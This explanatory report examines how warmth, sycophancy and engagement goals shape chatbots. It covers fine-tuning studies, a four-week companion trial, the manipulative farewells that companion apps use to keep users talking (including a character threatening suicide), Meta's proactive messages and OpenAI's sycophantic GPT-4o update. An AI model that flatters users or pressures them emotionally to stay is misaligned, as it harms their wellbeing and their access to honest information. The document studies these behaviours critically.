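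Several checks support the claim that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but length explained only part of the increase in errors, which was still 6.99 points after adjusting for it.

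The most important check was a "cold" control, which tested whether fine-tuning on these conversations was enough to damage a model even without the warmth. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and fine-tuned Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

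This is good evidence, but the cold rewrites aren't a neutral baseline. The Oxford team instructed GPT-4o to remove reassurance and deliver information efficiently, and training on those rewrites may itself teach a model to answer more accurately. A fairer comparison would use the original replies, but the team didn't run one.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept the original replies, another used the Oxford team's warm style, and the third matched the tone to the task: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and other high-stakes questions, and warm only for emotional ones. They trained three models of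 about eight billion parameters on each version and ran eleven tests.

Averaged over the three models, the changes from the untrained versions were:

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7 points | −6 points | −5 points |
| General knowledge | −7 points | −7 points | −8 points |
| Medical exam questions | −5 points | −5 points | −4 points |
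| Mathematics | −13 points | −8 points | −6 points |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 points | +5 points | +20 points |
| Empathy in counselling (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.38 |

On the three factual tests that both studies used, training on the original replies lowered scores as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling conversations, while the tests mostly consist of single questions, so a model that learns to imitate the conversations gets worse at the tests whatever its tone.

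The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, though for one pass instead of two, and with larger corrections at each step. Heavier training of this kind is more likely to make a model forget things. Their models were also all small. The only model in both studies is the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the one model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment, and the cold control left it out. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that warmth caused the factual errors in small, heavily trained models, but the cold control is still evidence against blaming the training data in larger, lightly trained ones. Training the larger models on the 1,617 conversations with their original replies would do much to settle the question.

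The no-tone control also has a weakness. It uses the original ShareGPT replies, whereas an AI rewrote the warm ones and could have cleaned up their content as well as changing their tone. This might be why DeepSeek's model lost 14 points of general knowledge with the original replies but only 5 with the warm ones.

Shi and colleagues' other experiments suggest that warmth does make models worse, in honesty more than in knowledge. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and in some cases came from the same sources. Warm training on this set changed scores on the three factual tests by at most 3 points, but honesty under pressure fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. The honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its answer to a neutral question when pressed, for example by a user who demands an article proving that the moon landing was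 a hoax. Training with tone matched to the task changed the honesty scores by −8, +20 and −6 points. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller changes could be chance, but the warm version of each model did worse than the matched one.

Sycophancy is harder to compare because Shi and colleagues measured it with opinion questions, on which the original Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time. Warmth could hardly have raised that rate, so the test provides little evidence for or against the Oxford finding. Matching tone to the task lowered the rate only to about 90%.

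The Oxford team also tested warm system prompts without any training, so the training data can't explain those results. With the warm prompt, the small Llama's accuracy fell from 55% to 43% on medical exam questions and from 74% to 58% on questions about common misconceptions. The comparison prompt told the model to focus on accuracy, so part of the drop may come from losing that instruction. But a moderately warm prompt lowered accuracy by only 2 points and 1 point on the same tests, which suggests that the amount of warmth matters. The effect also depended on the model, as GPT-4o-mini lost little accuracy on either test. The small Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt gave it some structure to follow.

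Steering experiments support the same conclusion. When Kirk and colleagues increased the steering strength from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%, while scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a few per cent of normal between −1 and +1. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the result. Together, the experiments provide much stronger evidence of a link between warmth and telling people what they want to hear than of a general loss of knowledge.

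That link isn't inevitable. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that a reply is sycophantic only if it shifts towards a cue from the user and becomes less truthful, less critical or less complete as a result. The chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic if it tells Ruth that her worry makes sense but also that she has asked the same question for several nights. Agreeing that he must be busy, because she clearly hopes so, would be sycophantic as well as warm.

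Current models still don't reliably strike this balance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that stressed accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven became significantly more likely to ignore or dismiss the user's feelings. With a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models tested avoided this problem. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests, which the Oxford and Shi studies mostly used, would miss most of them.

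### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk and colleagues also tested how a relationship-seeking chatbot affects people. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of the dial, from −1 to +1. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their emotional lives or about government policy. Some had a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

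Besides making the model kinder, the vector makes it joke, show simulated emotion, claim experiences it hasn't had and reveal more about "itself" as the weeks pass. The main results compare the two positive settings with the two negative ones, so they show the difference between a friendly chatbot and a distant one. The difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one would probably be smaller.

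| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

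Participants liked the friendlier chatbot more and grew more attached to it, but found it no more useful and ended the month no healthier. The confidence intervals for health rule out all but small average effects in either direction over four weeks. They don't rule out serious harm to a few people, or effects that take longer to appear.

The appeal also faded. In the first session the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4, partly because people warmed to the distant versions. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. Raters who compare two replies, and users who give a thumbs-up on the first day, judge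 warmth when it is most appealing, so training on their feedback would push a chatbot towards more warmth than people enjoy after a month. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that short-term approval can mislead a company in other ways too.

About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if they also talk about their feelings instead of politics. These figures are less reliable than the averages. The researchers classified people by whether their scores trended up or down, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one, and they measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness. The measure doesn't justify calling this pattern "dependency", as they do.

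Ratings and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and fell at +1, where the chatbot may have become overbearing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.3.

### Letting users choose the personality

Kirk and colleagues note that major providers have begun to let users choose between, for example, a warm and friendly tone and a professional or robotic one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an OpenAI help page on customising ChatGPT's personality.

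People want different things from a chatbot, which is a good reason to offer such a menu. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants beforehand what an ideal AI should be like, 56% fell into a group that was fairly keen on humanlike, friendly systems and 44% into a more sceptical one. Any single tone would suit one group badly. If Ruth wants bluntness, a setting that reliably provides it serves her better than a company's guess at what she needs.

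Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is a weaker safeguard than it seems, though. People choose early, when a friendly chatbot is most appealing, and may not realise they are choosing more than a style. In the trial, people on average still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but those with a relationship-seeking version placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale than those with a distant one. They were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. For users who never open the menu, the company still decides by setting the default. A company could also use the menu to compare how often users return to each personality, then make the most habit-forming one the default, though none of these studies reports that a company has done so.

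### Does warmth bring people back?

None of these experiments measured retention, so they don't show that warmth raises it. The Oxford and Shi studies tested models on questions and had no users. Kirk and colleagues had users, but paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. About 91% of those who began treatment finished, with no difference between the settings of the dial, as one would expect if people were coming back for the money. People who say they will probably seek AI companionship in future also may not open an app on day 30.

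Attachment may not lead to continued use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games every day. Four weeks after the study ended, only 22% of the chatbot group (14 of 65) said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group (40 of 65). The study didn't isolate the effect of warmth, since it had no less-warm chatbot for comparison, but its results are a reason not to assume that companionship is habit-forming for most people who try it.

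Evidence on conversation length leans the other way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience predicted conversations more than 50% longer. But these are correlations, and the logs include people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Someone already absorbed in a chatbot is more likely both to flirt with it and to keep talking. Culture may also matter. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which measured the number and length of users' messages, reports that the effects of humanlike design on engagement differed around the world.

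Finding out whether warmth raises retention would require a month-long A/B test of warmer and cooler versions of the same chatbot on ordinary, unpaid users. Chai ran a test of this design for its reward models, and any large chatbot company could run one for tone. Until one publishes the results, the claim that warmth raises retention is plausible but unproven. Kirk and colleagues do show, however, that a company choosing the level of warmth users rated most engaging would also be choosing the level at which they became most attached to the chatbot, with no measurable gain in their wellbeing.

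## How companion apps keep users from leaving

When a user types "I'm off to bed", a companion app can wish her good night or give her a reason to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how popular apps respond to goodbyes, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes their findings. Between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation. De Freitas calls a goodbye a "voluntary signal" that companies earning money from engagement will be tempted to exploit.

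### Goodbyes on six apps

The team held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. A simulated user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers read the chatbot's last reply and sorted attempts to keep the user there into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
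| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook (fear of missing out) | Offers to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The apps differed widely in how often they used any of them:

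| App | Manipulative replies | 95% range for a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 57% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 31% | 25–37% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | 20–33% |
| Chai | 13.5% | 9–18% |
| Flourish | 0% | 0–2% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Including Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, would lower the average to 31.2%. One version of the paper's abstract gave 43%. The four apps other than Chai average 43.4%, so the 43% may come from a calculation that left Chai out, though this is a guess. The description of De Freitas's August 2026 talk in *The Prompt* (2026), a webinar series from the HBS AI Institute, gives the figure as "over one-third", which fits 37.4%.

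The researchers also wrote the goodbyes themselves, so only the apps' replies were real in what the abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". They picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, made a new profile each time on Replika, and used a programming interface for Chai and Flourish. The rates therefore describe what a newcomer might see after a few messages, and some of the differences between apps may come from the choice of characters.

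### What the replies did to people

To test whether these tactics work, the team recruited 1,161 people to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

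| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, and the curiosity hook worked best by a wide margin. Participants whom the chatbot, Jessie, told that it wanted to say one more thing before they went sent nearly sixteen times as many messages as the neutral group. The paper's "up to 14x" refers to the increase. The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. The hook kept people about 80 seconds longer and drew a little over three more messages, which averaged fewer than five words each.

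Part of this effect arose because Jessie withheld the "one more thing" until the participant replied, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to send at least one message. That doesn't explain the other two or three messages, but a product team that counted messages would count the required one as engagement too.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, so people didn't stay because they were having a good time. The hook doesn't need an established relationship, since it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In the first experiment, anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, though not why they stayed longer. Many were telling the chatbot off, including one participant who replied "Are you threatening me?" to the restraint message.

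Curiosity and anger probably don't explain all of the extra messages, and ordinary politeness may explain some of the rest. In the follow-up, participants' reported curiosity accounted statistically for only about 0.3 extra messages per person, whereas the hook had added more than three in the first experiment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again and found that 75% restated that they were leaving and 43% answered courteously. After one chatbot's repeated pleas, a participant assured it that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself too.

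The main weakness of these experiments is that the participants were paid and had never talked to Jessie before. Regular users might find a needy farewell more persuasive because they care about the character, or they might learn to ignore it. The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day.

The ratings of the fictional app suggest that some tactics would drive users away. People who read the restraint or neglect messages were much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook didn't raise any of these ratings significantly, though it may have looked better because the neutral farewell used for comparison was a curt "Okay. That's all for now". If the result holds, a company that measured both the messages and the complaints that each farewell produced would drop the restraint and neglect messages and keep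 the hook.

De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting the manipulation in a curiosity hook, though readers in his experiment rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral line. Noticing the manipulation seems to help users resist it. According to the description of his 2026 talk, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay because they are curious. This gives companies a reason to make their hooks subtle.

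### What a clinging reply says about training

Chai's results make it harder to infer a company's objective from its chatbot's goodbyes. Chai published a method for training chatbots to lengthen conversations, yet of the five companion apps, its app had the lowest rate of using tactics to keep users from leaving. The method would be expected to produce a high rate, because its continuation label rewards replies that users answer, and every tactic in the experiment got more answers than a plain goodbye.

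The rate of manipulative farewells alone is weak evidence of how much a reward model contributed. Suppose an app drafts sixteen replies, the number Chai's founder has mentioned, and always shows a manipulative farewell if it has one. With this best-of-N selection, 13.5% of the farewells it showed would be manipulative even if only 0.9% of its drafts were, a fifteenfold increase. An app that showed its first draft, with no selection, would have the same rate if 13.5% of its drafts were manipulative. PolyBuzz's 59% could likewise come from heavy optimisation for engagement or from a model that often produces manipulative farewells without it.

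A model trained on role-play data may resist a goodbye because a character in a story would. Tense scenes in stories rarely end with a simple goodbye, and online role-players conventionally write actions, such as grabbing someone's arm, between asterisks. This can't be the only factor, however, because Chai's early chatbot was itself fine-tuned on novels.

Character prompts, which describe the character a model should play, are another likely cause. If someone writes a character as a jealous boyfriend, the model will act jealous when the user leaves, even if its developers never trained it for retention. The company can still influence how often this happens. If it ranks characters by usage, possessive characters that keep users talking may rise to the top of the list, where newcomers (and the Harvard team) would find them. The engagement objective would then be in the ranking, and auditors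 who examined only the chatbot's training would miss it.

A chatbot can stay in character and still let a user leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, includes scenarios that check whether a character coerces the user into staying. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays a bartender whose customer wants to pay and walk home alone. The bartender agrees at once: "No lecture, no water." This was an easier test than an ordinary goodbye because the customer had asked not to be talked into staying.

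De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells in Flourish, a wellbeing app, and take this as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish probably also differs from role-play apps in its characters and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate purpose. The team leaves open whether the manipulative tactics come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. Chai could answer this for its own app by running the same characters with and without its reward model and counting the manipulative farewells.

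How a chatbot picked up a behavior matters less once the company knows about the behavior. If training on role-play data accidentally leads a chatbot to plead with users to stay, and the company keeps the pleading because it lengthens sessions, the company has made it a retention tool.

### Sixteen people in relationships with AI companions

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined much longer attachments through interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some of the relationships had lasted more than a year. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats. A companion paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), reports that twelve of them shared these through diary entries and one provided a full log.

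Participants said their companions ended turn after turn with another question, which left few natural stopping points in a conversation. When one man told his companion he felt better, it asked him to describe the feeling further, or to stay quiet and let it "sweet-talk" him. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam said its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

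When a woman on Character.AI tried to break up with a companion that had criticised her clothes and called her an idiot, it threatened to kill itself if she left. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book she hadn't read, so the threat more likely came from the character's description than from any training for retention. She said the experience left her scared to try another AI relationship. Character.AI had no safeguard that stopped a character from threatening suicide when a user wanted to leave.

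Another participant said her companion, on an app called BIMOBIMO, would get angry and block her, and she had to win it back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, "and then you have to pay for more". Her account doesn't establish that the company designed the arguments to sell messages, but the daily limit means that even arguments she didn't want can bring in revenue.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their chat excerpts and interviews show only what the companions wrote and how people felt about it, not what the developers intended. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and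 approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

Six of the sixteen had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked why it was worried. A chatbot can evidently act like an insecure partner even when it isn't sold as a companion, which again suggests that role-play is a cause. Engagement training could still be a cause too, because general assistants also learn from user feedback.

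An assistant with a good memory can also make leaving harder without pleading, because users would lose what it remembers about them by switching to another chatbot. *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (The News International, 2026) reports that people told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app and posted its answers, which listed dates, events and small shared habits. One repost passed 14 million views. Such answers show users what they would lose, but the trend isn't evidence of a retention strategy, since the users were mostly joking and people share the most striking answers.

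Some participants in the diary study valued their companions a great deal. A Kindroid user said that talking to a character who shared his experience of being autistic helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He was both a satisfied customer and someone who couldn't quit. He had tried to leave the app and gone back because the animated characters seemed so lifelike.

Such mixed cases are hard to score automatically. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, counts cliffhangers, making users feel guilty for being away, and phrases such as "I'm always here for you" as engagement hooks, unless the user explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion. This exception makes sense for friendly reassurance, since someone who wants a companion presumably wants it to be available. But it seems too broad because it also covers guilt, and a user can ask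 for a companion without asking to be made to feel guilty for leaving.

### Messages to users who have already left

After Ruth closes the app, the company can still send her a notification. When one woman in the diary study visited her real-life boyfriend's city, her Character.AI companion sent a series of messages asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and telling her "I could be better." Another participant suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting", but she still felt responsible for the companion and thought it might need her company to feel alive.

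The best-documented project of this kind is Meta's Project Omni, an effort to train its chatbots to message users first. Business Insider reported in July 2025 on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company that was helping with the training. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the project's aim as to "provide value for users" and ultimately to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Stuff's *Meta confirms working on proactive chatbots* (2025) reports that Meta then confirmed it was building the feature for bots made in AI Studio, its tool for creating custom characters.

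These messages are easier to classify than a clinging farewell because their stated purpose includes retention. The chatbots would draw on earlier conversations, so the memory that helps them give relevant answers would also help them write messages that bring users back. In one sample from Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend*, the chatbot wishes the user "a harmonious day" and offers film recommendations. The message is hardly sinister, and some people would like it. The guidelines show what Meta hoped the messages would do, but the press accounts contain no results, so it isn't known whether the messages raised retention.

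Meta also set limits. A bot could write first only to someone who had started a chat and exchanged at least five messages within two weeks, and if the person ignored the first follow-up, it wouldn't send another. The second rule protects users because they can stop the messages by not replying. The five-message rule is weaker, because Ruth would exchange that many in a single evening, and anyone who meets it has already shown that they will talk to the bot.

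Personal agents, which handle tasks such as email and travel on someone's behalf, can be useful because they message first. If a user's train is cancelled, she wants to know before she asks, whether or not she has used the agent lately. But if the agent writes because she hasn't opened the app for three days, the message primarily serves the company's retention figures, however caring the wording. Agents could easily obscure this reason by adding a minor piece of news to the message. An auditor would therefore need to see the rule that triggered the message as well as its text.

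### Replika's changes of direction

People have used Replika for emotional support, romance, or both. Marcus's *Don't Go Breaking My Heart* quotes a Vice report that many people used the app to support their mental health. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, a user in her 50s said it let her explore intimacy and romance "in a safe space". De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play, which gave the company a financial interest in these romances.

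In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. After users protested, Luka restored the feature, but only for "legacy users", according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*.

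Luka's compromise, which gave existing users back the companion they knew, is hard to interpret. Those users were the ones in distress, so it could have been an act of care. They were also the ones who might cancel their subscriptions. A company that cared only about its users could have made the same decision as one that cared only about revenue, so the decision alone doesn't reveal which reason mattered more to Luka.

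De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In the 30 days after Replika's change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, which many users found colder than GPT-4o, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

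These figures exaggerate how bad the average user felt, because people with a complaint are more likely to post and Reddit attracts heavy users. The posts also can't establish that anyone became clinically depressed. But they give good reason to think that a change prompted by a regulator's safety concerns badly hurt some people. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. Attachment also gives the company an argument against removing a harmful feature, since the users most attached to the feature will suffer most when it goes.

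Better endings might reduce that harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of companion communities, found that companies treat these relationships as indefinite and don't deliberately plan how they end. Users who blamed the platform for a change and thought it might be reversed got stuck in long attempts to bring the old companion back. Those who chose to end the relationship themselves and saw the ending as final found closure more easily. A chatbot that responds to that choice with "before you go" makes such an ending harder.

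## Deciding which model to release

A company can end up with a chatbot that keeps people coming back even if nobody trained it to do that. It only has to build several versions, reject any that fail its safety tests, and release the one with the best usage figures.

### Choosing among five versions

Suppose a company trains five versions of a chatbot purely for helpfulness. The training recipes differ slightly, so the versions do too. The company rejects any version that scores below 95% on its safety tests, gives each of the others to 100,000 users and counts how many return the next day. The numbers are invented:

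| Version | Safety tests | Helpfulness score | Users back the next day | Replies that flatter the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 81 | 40.2% | 11% |
| B | 93% (rejected) | 84 | not tested | 9% |
| C | 98% | 83 | 40.0% | 8% |
| D | 96% | 82 | 41.4% | 19% |
| E | 97% | 80 | 40.6% | 13% |

The company releases D. With 100,000 users per version, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so D's lead of 1.4 points over C is clearly real. But the company has no test for flattery, so nobody sees the last column. Testers who read 20 replies from each version would find about four flattering ones from D and two from C, a difference that could easily be chance. A manager must then weigh a precise usage figure against a vague worry about tone, and will often go with the usage figure even when the worry is justified.

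D may have won for a good reason, such as clearer explanations. But if flattery does anything to bring people back, choosing by return visits will favour it on average. When both quantities follow a bell curve across versions, the expected flattery of the winner is

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

where $\mu$ is the average across versions, $\sigma$ is the spread, $\rho$ is the correlation between flattery and return visits, and $m_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.16 for five). If 12% of replies flatter on average, the spread is 4 points and the correlation is 0.5, the winner of five flatters in about 14.3% of replies. That is a small change. If each new set of versions starts from the last winner, though, five rounds bring the figure to about 24%. Dog breeders change a breed in much the same way.

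Choosing among a handful of models has a much weaker effect than training on millions of ratings, and it can only use differences that already exist between the models. Meta's proposal to screen versions by predicted heart reactions would make a similar selection before any user had tried them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose its best-known bad update. The company tests many small changes to its training separately, combines them into one updated model and evaluates the result. At the time, the evaluation included tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on "vibe checks" by experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test on a small number of users, but no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers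 on subjects such as suicide.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Several small changes can together make a model favour flattery even if none would do so alone. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4. The honest reply still wins by 0.6 with any one change, but the flattering reply wins by 0.2 with all three. Testing each change separately would therefore miss the problem.

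Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience-measurement company in early 2023, which some colleagues found odd. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

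Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. The two accounts of the episode agree on this much but differ elsewhere:

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What testers raised | Some said the model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy |
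| Why the update won | Users in the A/B test seemed to like it | Users preferred its replies and came back more often |
| What went wrong in training | Several changes together weakened the main reward | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| What replaced it | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from late March that also had a sycophancy problem |

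The disagreement about the warning matters most. Both accounts could be literally true, since a Slack discussion may have happened outside the formal review, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI's wording suggests that managers overruled a vague feeling. If the three employees who described the channel are right, colleagues had already named the problem, and the managers either knew about it or could easily have found out. The release would then look less like an innocent mistake, though neither account suggests that anyone wanted a flattering chatbot.

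The accounts of why HH won are easier to reconcile. OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns in A/B tests, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it could have seen the increase in return visits that the employees described, though it didn't mention one.

User approval was a reward in GPT-4o's training, and approval and return visits then helped OpenAI choose which version to release. OpenAI could find out how much training and selection each contributed to the model's sycophancy by testing the rejected versions. If they flattered users as much as the released version, HH, the training was to blame and the selection made little difference.

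OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of the model's absurd praise, including a reply that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

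In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that does them no good. OpenAI also presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in a fuller account about three days later, it described this feedback as an additional signal in this update.

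The A/B test didn't stop HH's release, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because of public ridicule. A model that flattered users less obviously might have stayed in use, as GG did. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH can explain few of these cases because it was available for only about four days, and executives had already begun to receive strange e-mails from users in March. The cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, but they are a reason to worry more about the versions OpenAI kept than about HH.

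According to a Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT was asking users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people pick the answer they prefer from two models. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

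Users' choices trained the model, put it at the top of a public ranking, and won it the internal A/B test. These results are weaker evidence that the model is good than three independent tests would be, because they all rely on the same kind of judgement. If people tend to prefer flattery when they compare two replies, all three measures will reward it. A test by experts with written criteria would add more information than another user vote.

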